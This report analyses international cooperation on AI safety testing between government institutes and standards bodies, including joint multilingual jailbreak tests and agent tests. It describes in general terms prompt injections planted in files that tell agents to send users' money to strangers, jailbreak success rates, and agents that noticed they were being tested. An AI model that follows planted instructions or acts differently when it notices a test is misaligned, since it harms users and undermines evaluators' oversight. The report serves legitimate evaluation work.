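# Why technical AI safety cooperation between states stalls or delivers

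## Which bodies are compared, and what counts as a usable result?

Technical cooperation on AI safety means governments jointly testing advanced AI systems and agreeing on methods and requirements for them. Standards committees have worked on AI since 2017. The testing work began in 2023, when the United Kingdom set up the first AI safety institute. These institutes are government bodies, or organisations appointed by a government, that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Other states followed within about a year. The United States and Japan built new institutes, while Singapore and the European Union gave the job to existing organisations, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Several institutes have since changed their names, including the British one, now the UK AI Security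 Institute, and the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Evaluations and standards

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. At its simplest, it is "a set of tasks presented to a model", according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the main international group of institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). A tester might give a model 500 multiple-choice chemistry questions and count the right answers. If a question has no single right answer, the tester, or often a second language model called an LLM judge, marks the responses against written criteria. Red-teamers try to get a model past its safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with, for example, an internet search. A pre-deployment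 evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model, so the tester needs either the developer's permission or a legal power to test it.

Scores depend on testing choices that may not be visible in a headline number. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts, a tester who reports the average success rate gets 30%. A tester who counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds gets 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and one who requires at least three successes gets about 16%. Results can also shift with the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers, and even the company whose servers run it.

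Two institutes can test the same model in good faith and still publish figures that are not comparable. One way to avoid this is a joint test, which institutes from several states plan, run or score together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one in which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led other members in checking how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

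A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods. It must be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", according to Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A guide that a group of institutes publishes on its own authority is not a standard in this sense. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) defines consensus as general agreement with no sustained opposition, on matters of substance, from any important part of the interests concerned. This "need not imply unanimity", but one important group can still hold up a text for as long as it keeps objecting to something substantial.

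A standard is not binding in itself; European Union law describes it as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Harmonised standards come close to being an exception. European standards organisations write them at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show that it complies by other means.

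### Why states might want to share them

A company can release a model in one country and have users in a hundred others the same day. The Network's members start from this point in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an early 2026 statement. They argue that people build and use advanced AI across borders and languages, and so need shared ways to understand it. They add that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, which no institute can check thoroughly with only its own staff and languages.

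Capacity is the more pressing reason, because very few people do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that probably a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. The UK institute alone reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart works with substantially less. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, found fairly stable arrangements for setting standards in about two-thirds of the 24 countries it covered, but fewer than 40% had them for red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety auditing. The researchers counted arrangements visible in public documents, which is not a measure of skill, but it is plausible that more states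 can write rules about tests than can run them.

A state that cannot test AI systems may rely on one that can, but it then has less control over the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studies twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's joint tests, and distinguishes a gap in capacity from a gap in control. An institute can supply tasks, translations and expertise to a shared evaluation and still have no say over its priorities, its scoring or whether anyone repeats it.

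If two governments each want evidence that a model is safe, and each prescribes its own test, the developer must run both and may get conflicting answers. *Safer together*, an article published by the think tank The Future Society shortly before the Network's first meeting in 2024, proposes mutual recognition, under which a test at one institute would count at all of them. This works only if the other institutes trust how the first one prompted and scored the model, so it requires a shared method. *Safer together* also concedes that national priorities differ, that sensitive data are hard to share, and that an institute that relies on a partner for a critical kind of test loses access to it if the partner's government stops cooperating.

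### The bodies compared

The comparison covers six kinds of body.

- The Network consists of institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union; it formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025.
- Bilateral agreements link two institutes directly, as when the British and American ones agreed in 2024 to build "a common approach to AI safety testing", to attempt at least one joint test and to explore staff exchanges, in a text that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes.
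- JTC 21 is the joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC that writes standards to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.
- SC 42 is its global counterpart, which ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, set up with the IEC in 2017.
- Expert drafting groups write a particular document at the request of states; for the International AI Safety Report, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, while the experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
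- The partnerships that lapsed or lost their separate existence are the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, the Global Partnership on AI, and the talks on AI that the United States and China opened in 2024.

National standards organisations, some of them private associations, hold the seats on JTC 21 and SC 42, so the members of the six bodies are not always states. All six try to produce technical work on AI that holds in more than one country.

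### Grading output and measuring lateness

The scale below grades what the bodies produced. Meetings and declarations are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to whether anyone got something they could use. The scale is this report's own, and none of the bodies has agreed to it.

| Grade | What exists | What would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing published | A working group meets, and no document follows |
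| 1 | A statement of intent | Ministers announce that their institutes will test models together |
| 2 | A published method, dataset or finding | The institutes release test questions that anyone can download |
| 3 | Something a named outside body uses | A hospital regulator that had no part in the work adopts the questions |
| 4 | Something with legal or operational effect | The Commission cites a harmonised standard, or a developer delays a release because of a test result |

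An output counts as usable from grade 2, when a body has published a method that outsiders can apply rather than only stated an intention. To move from grade 2 to grade 3, it must have a named user other than the body that wrote it, so a claim that a guide is "widely used" is not enough. Each output keeps its own grade because the grades are ranks: a 4 is not worth two 2s, and an average across a body's outputs would mean nothing. The scale measures reach rather than quality, so a flawed dataset that a regulator adopts still gets a 3.

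Lateness is a simple subtraction:

lateness = delivery date − promised date

The promised date is the first one that the body, or whoever commissioned the work, announced in public, so a body can't erase a delay by moving its deadline. If the work has not appeared yet, its lateness so far is a minimum. If nobody promised a date, lateness is undefined rather than zero, so a body without deadlines does not get credit for being on time.

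A late result can be more useful than a punctual one, so punctuality alone is a poor way to judge a committee. Suppose two committees both promise something on medical chatbots by 1 June. The first publishes a declaration that day in which its members agree that testing medical chatbots is important. It scores a 1. The second has promised 2,000 test questions with answers that doctors have checked, but its members quarrel over the answers and it publishes the following March, nine months late. By that summer two health regulators are using the questions, so it scores a 3. The delay still matters, because the regulators had no test for those nine months and the chatbots they wanted to examine may have changed in the meantime.

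### Four design features

The bodies differ in many ways, including their founders and budgets. Four features are visible in public documents and can be changed by the states that set up a body.

A mandate is the formal task and powers that states give a body. Some mandates name a product, others only a field of interest, and few include any power over AI developers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the founding institutes as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety", which could cover almost any activity. Members of one body can also have very different mandates at home. The EU AI Office, which represents the Union in the Network, enforces the AI Act, while most other members advise and do research.

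In this comparison, a deadline is a date that someone sets for a specific product before the work is finished. It matters who sets the date and whether anything happens when it passes. A date in a law, on which companies' obligations depend, puts a different kind of pressure on a committee than a date in its own work plan.

Staffing means the people who have paid time for the work. Funding is a rough and uneven guide to it. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations reported over £100 million in initial funding for the UK institute and $10 million for the American one in its 2024/25 budget. But a body with large members can still be short of staff, because the members' employees may all be busy with national work. This is why a secretariat, the permanent staff who keep a body's work going between meetings, is important. *Safer together* weighs three ways to give the Network one. Rotating the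 job among members would share the work but lose some institutional memory at each handover. A fixed home in one country would give continuity, but other members might suspect the host of steering. An intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD would bring legitimacy but slower procedures. Since December 2025 the Network has instead had a coordinator, the United Kingdom, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American National Standards Institute provides a formal secretariat for SC 42.

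Information-sharing rules determine who may see the models, test questions and results, and who may publish them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about a test's purpose and method but to withhold material such as datasets on biological weapons and techniques for defeating safeguards. Publishing test questions can spoil the test, because they can leak into the training data of later models. Adan and colleagues point out that levels of access can differ, with one participant running the model and another working only with outputs that someone else has produced.

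### Limits of the comparison

Six kinds of body are far too few for statistical analysis, and the four features tend to occur together. A committee with a legal mandate usually also has a legal deadline, and often money from the same source, so one cannot tell from its record which of these produced its results. States may also grant strong mandates mainly where they already agree.

The documents are also uneven. Adan and colleagues tried to code what every Network member did in three joint tests, which produced 29 records. They found that the report on the first test names only the institutes that led it. They also found no evidence that Canada ran a model in any of the three tests, and could not tell from their sources whether that was Canada's choice. Confidential work is even harder to grade. If two institutes test a model in private and the developer quietly fixes it, the work leaves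 no public record and scores 0 on the scale, even though it may have been the most valuable thing either institute did that year. Grades for bilateral cooperation are therefore best read as minimums.

The bodies also attempt tasks of different difficulty. Ten institutes can quickly agree on a page of principles. A standard that tells manufacturers how to prove that a system is accurate enough for the law has to get past objections from companies, consumer groups and national delegations, and nobody may yet know how to measure the property in question. If one body publishes principles on time and another delivers a standard late, that isn't evidence that the first was better designed. Age matters too, because it takes time for outsiders to start using a body's work. The Network finished its first guide in July 2026, so outsiders have had five months to start using it, whereas SC 42 has been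 at work for nine years.

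## What did the institutes' three joint tests of AI models produce?

The Network has published three joint tests, all within eight months. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in late 2024. In early 2025 a larger group tested how well models keep to safety rules in ten languages, and in July 2025 it tested how safely AI agents behave. Each time, the institutes cared more about learning how to test together than about the models' scores, so it is fairest to judge the tests on their methods and datasets.

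### The pilot

In October and November 2024 the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests a model in 14 languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy for current models, but used them because they wanted to study the process of testing.

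They also used two open-source programs, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore. Both send questions to a model, record the answers and apply the scoring rule, so a tester doesn't have to write code for these steps for each benchmark.

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the Americans got 96.4% and Singapore got 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on how much text the model could write. If the limit cuts the model off mid-reasoning, it never states an answer and the software marks the problem wrong. The other was output parsing, the step in which the software picks the final answer out of the text. If it picks out the wrong text, a correct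 solution is also marked wrong. Once these settings matched, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The model was the same throughout, but a reader could easily mistake a gap of six points for a difference between two models. After the repair, the British score of 94.8% was still 1.6 points below the American one, and the margins of error, 0.6 and 0.5 points, aren't quite large enough to explain the difference. This may be because the British team seems to have used different worked examples.

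The scores on SQuAD 2.0 were further apart. The teams had deliberately prompted the model in different ways, so there was no error to fix.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | none | no | basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | four | no | basic | 77.5 |
| US | none | yes | detailed, tuned to the benchmark | 82.7 |

F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

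F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "Norman army" and the model writes "large Norman army". Precision is then 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The extra word lowers the score by a fifth, so telling the model to answer briefly can raise its score without improving its understanding of the passage.

None of the three SQuAD scores is the single correct one. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should put effort into the prompt, while someone interested in what ordinary users get may prefer a plain prompt. The institutes suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies and agreeing on methods before a test begins, for instance by registering the experiment in advance.

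Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had used English worked examples for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and built the next test around them.

### Safety rules in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the language part of the second exercise, while the United Kingdom led a parallel part on cybersecurity. The institutes published a summary in February 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris, and a full report on the language part in June.

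*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the multilingual test worked. It started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules. Staff at the institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages or corrected machine translations, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Some languages got only part of the set; Cantonese had about 150 prompts. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on Moonshot and sent the responses to the other institutes. Their annotators decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and an LLM judge rated the same responses.

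On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. These averages hide large differences between kinds of harm. The Japanese institute ran the jailbreaking prompts itself and found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. On privacy, by contrast, English responses scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other.

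Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One Cantonese prompt was meant to check whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in a work such as T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators worked in Canada, where that copyright expired in 2016, so the model had nothing to refuse. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, but concede that this makes it hard to show that two versions are equally difficult.

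The LLM judge's ratings differed from people's for about 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages the figure was 5% or less. A low figure can still hide many missed unacceptable responses, as the Japanese team's detailed counts show. The team examined 400 responses from each of two models to one set of prompts. People found 111 of these 800 responses unacceptable, and the judge rated 59 of those acceptable, missing 53% of them. Its ratings of acceptability still differed from people's in only 7% of cases, because it correctly accepted the other 689 responses.

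Such misses often happened when a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One user claimed to have a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the hair sample needed to contain. The judge accepted the response because of the warnings, while the human annotator thought it helped the user run the test.

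The true disagreement may have been larger. The Japanese team reported that annotators, while deciding, could see the judge's verdict and which model had written the response. The institutes fixed this in their next exercise by keeping the judge's verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet.

### Agents that handle data and money

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account or a database, to work through a task in several steps. The Network published its test of agents on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part, but the United States did not.

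Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports in detail. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user wanted something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Other tasks involved no malicious intent, but a careless agent could still cause harm. For example, one user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so failures caused no real harm.

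The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14 to 35%. In the language test, the best category had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues take the drop as a sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, though they note that the models and topics differed between the tests.

The comparison is weaker still because an agent failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or couldn't work the tools. In English, this happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks. A pass rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that the agent acted dangerously in the other 54%.

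Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's annotators found that planted instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. They also saw agents start a harmful task but not finish it because a tool broke. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

Each model attempted each task once per language, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Some agents also identified their environment as artificial. One invented an identity for an application for a US social security number, then wrote that such simulations should be used responsibly, so it is hard to tell what it would have done with a real form.

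The two LLM judges that marked the agents' work did worse than the judge in the language test. One disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the British institute (UK AISI). Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still classed the result as an outright refusal. People also found the marking difficult. For instance, they had to decide whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

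France and South Korea ran their own variations. South Korea tested 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, five times each and found no significant effect on the larger model's pass rate. France rewrote the judge's prompt so that it no longer asked whether a task was malicious, because the testers already knew the answer.

### Hacking puzzles

The United Kingdom led the other half of the agent test. Together with Australia and the EU AI Office, it gave two open models, E and F, puzzles in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system or file. Forty professional-level puzzles came from a benchmark called Cybench, and 79 easier ones came from Intercode. The American institute did not take part, but the testers used its published code for Cybench. Each model usually got ten attempts at each puzzle. The testers then changed one setting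 at a time to see which settings affected the score.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most, while most of the other test settings mattered little. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, the models succeeded in 57 to 68% of attempts on Intercode and in 8 to 11% on Cybench. Extra reasoning instructions didn't help. Doubling the limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no additional successes. Model E reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly by repeating steps without making progress. Model F was far more likely to give up.

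Repeating the tests did matter. On about half of the Intercode puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been weak evidence of whether it could solve them. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which is useful for planning tests because ten attempts cost twice as much as five. The variation between attempts also weakens the fraud and leakage results, which rest on single attempts.

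Some of the puzzles were faulty. One prompt referred the agent to encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files and time-outs, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better agent could probably have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may still be too low.

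The testers recommended trying out the settings on a few tasks before the full test, setting the text allowance past the point where raising it helps, and checking that every task can be solved. The first recommendation rests partly on the effect of temperature, on which the published findings conflict. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F was much less sensitive. Their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary reverse the two models. Several separate analyses also find Model E more sensitive, so the list is probably wrong. The advice holds either way, but outsiders can't repeat the runs to check which model was more sensitive, because the institutes never named the models.

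### Who ran the models

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models in it, according to records that Adan and colleagues published in November 2026. The other members' roles varied more.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
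| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out the seven members that the pilot report doesn't name. A zero in the last column means only that no published source mentions a model run.

Kenya's role grew between the language test and the agent test. In the first, its staff annotated and analysed the Swahili responses. In the second, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. Singapore then ran these tasks on Moonshot and supplied the annotation guide. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to run the test again or to reuse what it had helped to build. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran models in the agent test but has no recorded part in designing the tasks.

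National wealth doesn't explain the division of labour, since Canada's role resembled Kenya's. The LLM judges were least reliable in Swahili, Hindi and Telugu. Kenya had no recorded part in designing the judges' instructions, and India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, isn't a member of the Network. Adan and colleagues argue that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring, but they don't claim that this caused the errors.

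### What made the tests possible, and what that ruled out

The institutes could finish each exercise within months largely because they avoided anything that needed long negotiations. Most of the models were open, so an institute could download and run them without asking the developer. The fraud and leakage tasks involved closed models, but the institutes withheld their names. In the language test they named both models without revealing which results belonged to which, so a hospital that uses Gemma 2 can't look up that model's results. Nearly all the questions came from public benchmarks, which spared the institutes any dispute over who could see them. A lead institute with working software ran the main tests and gave all the others the same marking instructions.

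These choices ruled out testing unreleased models or using questions too dangerous to publish. Public questions may also have been in a model's training data. The exercises could show that a method works on models anyone can already use, but a government couldn't use them to judge whether a company's next model was safe to release.

The institutes used meetings as deadlines. They had the pilot ready for the Network's first gathering in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. In the pilot's report they set the Paris summit as the target for their next joint work, and they finished the summary on time. The full report came four months later, but nobody seems to have promised a date for it, so it can't be classed as late or on time.

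Fixed dates probably made the tests less thorough. In the hacking test, the testers had time to try only two variations of the prompt and two of the tools. To save time, they also limited their automated search of the transcripts to the standard runs on Intercode. In the language test, the institutes saved time by using single runs, although they had first checked in a few languages that repeated runs gave similar results.

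Not every meeting produced a test. Adan and colleagues found no Network exercise published after July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute reported that when the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they presented a guide to good practice and several articles on open questions. They planned to produce more guidance next, especially on agents. The lead institutes may have had other priorities by then, or the members may have decided that they had learned enough from joint tests to start writing down the lessons, but the published documents don't show which.

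### Reuse by members and outsiders

Two members, Singapore and South Korea, did continue joint testing. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data while doing routine office work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) traces the design to problems in the earlier agent test. Agents had noticed that data such as bob@example.com was fake, so the two institutes used more realistic names and tools. Judges had struggled with vague criteria, so the institutes gave each task 5 to 15 specific conditions, for example that no email disclosed a password-like access key.

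Both institutes ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models, for 660 runs in all. The best model completed 39% of the tasks both correctly and without any leak in Singapore's runs, and 8% in South Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their software and set-up, some of which they had accepted deliberately. Large differences therefore remained 14 months after the pilot, even between two experienced institutes, but this time they expected them and published both sets of results. The three models ranked in the same order in both countries, which suggests that such tests are better at comparing models than at measuring how safe any one of them is.

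The specific conditions seem to have helped the LLM judge. In both countries, it disagreed with human reviewers about safety in 18% of the cases that people checked, compared with averages of 23% and 28% in the earlier agent test. This is weak evidence of progress, because the tasks were different and people checked only a tenth of the runs. The full report, which Singapore AISI (2026) published in June, covers 12 tasks and five categories of leak.

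The Network's work has had less visible effect outside its own membership. The prompts from the language test are in Moonshot's public repository, so anyone can repeat the test on a newer model. But the published record contains no example of a regulator, developer or standards body using them or adopting the agent tasks. This could be an undercount, because people who download a dataset rarely announce it. Inspect and Moonshot may well have many outside users, but both tools existed before the Network first met, so their popularity doesn't measure what the joint tests achieved. Each of the three exercises scores 2 on the scale from 0 to 4.

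## What has the network of AI safety institutes agreed on, and what has limited it?

The Network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted on 21 May 2024. In it, they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They suggested that their institutes might share information about models, monitor harms and incidents, and create evaluations and datasets together, but they set no dates or budget.

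*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) explains that Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but later took part only through the EU, while Kenya joined. The ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) named four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Incident monitoring was no longer among them. The plan for each area contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the members made no definite commitments to each other.

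The United States became the Network's first chair. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, said in a 2024 fact sheet on the launch that members would discuss the Network's governance and meeting schedule in San Francisco. Governments and foundations pledged over $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but none of that money was for running the Network. The members agreed to build a shared scientific basis for risk assessments, which they said should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The European Commission described the eventual aim for testing as "complementary testing among network members".

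### American policy changes

Within three months, a new American government had other priorities. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported in February 2025 that the administration had cancelled plans for the US institute's staff to attend the Paris summit. The Network held its second meeting there, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), so technical staff from the United States, which chaired the Network, seem to have missed it.

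In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce said in its 2025 statement on the change that the centre would still test models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. But it would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The second task put it in an awkward position in the Network, because the EU's representative there enforces the AI Act.

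Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the same core mission under a new name. The centre's list of tasks gives some support to both views. It kept the tests of dangerous capabilities, but staff now also had a political brief abroad.

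The Americans did attend the next meeting, in Vancouver in July 2025. The head of the South Korean institute said in an interview that members had agreed to keep working together although their governments' approaches were diverging (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members had also discussed renaming the Network, since the British and American institutes had changed their names, but some objected.

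Five months later the objections had gone, and CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego in December. There the United Kingdom became coordinator and the Network took its present name, which omits the word "safety". The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives a more political explanation, that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

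### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed on in San Diego and in their other work. As the UK AI Security Institute summarised it, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match;
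- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short;
- describe each evaluation separately in their reports;
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists;
- report uncertainty and design tests whose results hold outside the test;
- consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would dispute anything on the list. It scores 1 on the scale from 0 to 4 because it includes neither a threshold at which a result should worry a government nor a procedure that a tester could follow.

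Members and companies had not settled which measurements to put first when money and time are short, how much to publish, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. They also disagreed about whether evaluations should use risk models, which are accounts of how the ability a test measures could lead to real-world harm. If a model answers 80% of a set of chemistry questions, a government still needs to know who might misuse those answers and what else that person would need to cause harm. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, don't try to measure risk at all. But the members had promised a shared basis for risk assessments 15 months earlier, and they still had not agreed on how closely to tie their tests to risk.

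Individual institutes then addressed three of the questions in their own papers, which the UK AI Security Institute listed when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada's wrote about what to publish. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, and then to start with tests that need few resources and show whether a closer look is worthwhile. The list contains no paper on risk models or report templates.

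### The guide of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for the Seoul meeting. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they didn't build. It covers tests that software or an LLM judge can mark, and assumes evaluators will use existing tests rather than write new ones.

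An evaluator starts by writing down the purpose of the work and defining exactly what to measure. "Science ability" is too vague, but the ability to answer graduate-level science questions is specific enough. The evaluator then surveys public benchmarks and rejects any that don't fit. A benchmark on which all the leading models score 98% can't show which is better, and one whose answers are online may measure whether models have memorized them.

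The evaluator then decides how to prompt and score the models. The members advise scoring every model the same way. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

Evaluators often try several prompts and settings to find the ones that bring out a model's abilities. If they report the score on the same questions they used for tuning, it will probably be too high, because they chose settings that happened to work on those questions. The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with 4, tune with 146 and keep 50 for the final result.

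The split has a cost. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of correct answers to n questions is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the model gets half the questions right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with all 200 questions but about 14 with the final 50. A small benchmark may then not show whether one model is better than another. The members partly allow for this in a footnote, where they call the percentages a rule of thumb and say the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

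During the run, evaluators should start with a small batch, try each question several times and keep full logs. They should record the model's version, its settings, the company that served it and whether its safeguards were on. If an LLM marks the answers, people should check a representative sample of its marks. Evaluators should read transcripts for signs that the model recognised it was in a test or cheated, for example by finding the answers online. They should also compare early scores with the developer's own, since a large gap may mean that a faulty server has weakened the model.

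Much of this advice was already available in an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the draft, which has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The two main parts of the Network's guide have almost the same titles as the draft's first two, and the guide refers readers to the draft about ten times, usually for more detail. It also takes the three-way split from British work and refers to a Singaporean handbook on testing applications. So the guide draws most visibly on the three institutes that had run the pilot test. The Network added the agreement of all ten members and a shorter text for outside testers.

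The guide appeared 20 months after the San Francisco launch and 26 months after the Seoul statement. The founding documents set no date for guidance, so the guide wasn't late. The UK institute first promised detailed documentation in February 2026, saying it would come "later this year", and the Network met that deadline.

### What the guide leaves out

The members excluded most of the tests that bear directly on serious harm.

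| Left out | What such work could tell a government |
|---|---|
| Agent tests | Whether a model can carry out long tasks with tools |
| Safeguard tests | How easily users can get past a model's protections |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way, whatever it is able to do |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search |
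| Expert assessments | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level |
| Interpretation of results | What a score means for a decision |

An evaluator can use the guide to measure fairly reliably how many biology questions a model answers correctly, but the guide doesn't help them decide whether that makes the model dangerous. This omission is striking because the mission statement's only example of guidance that members planned to develop together was "interpreting tests of advanced systems."

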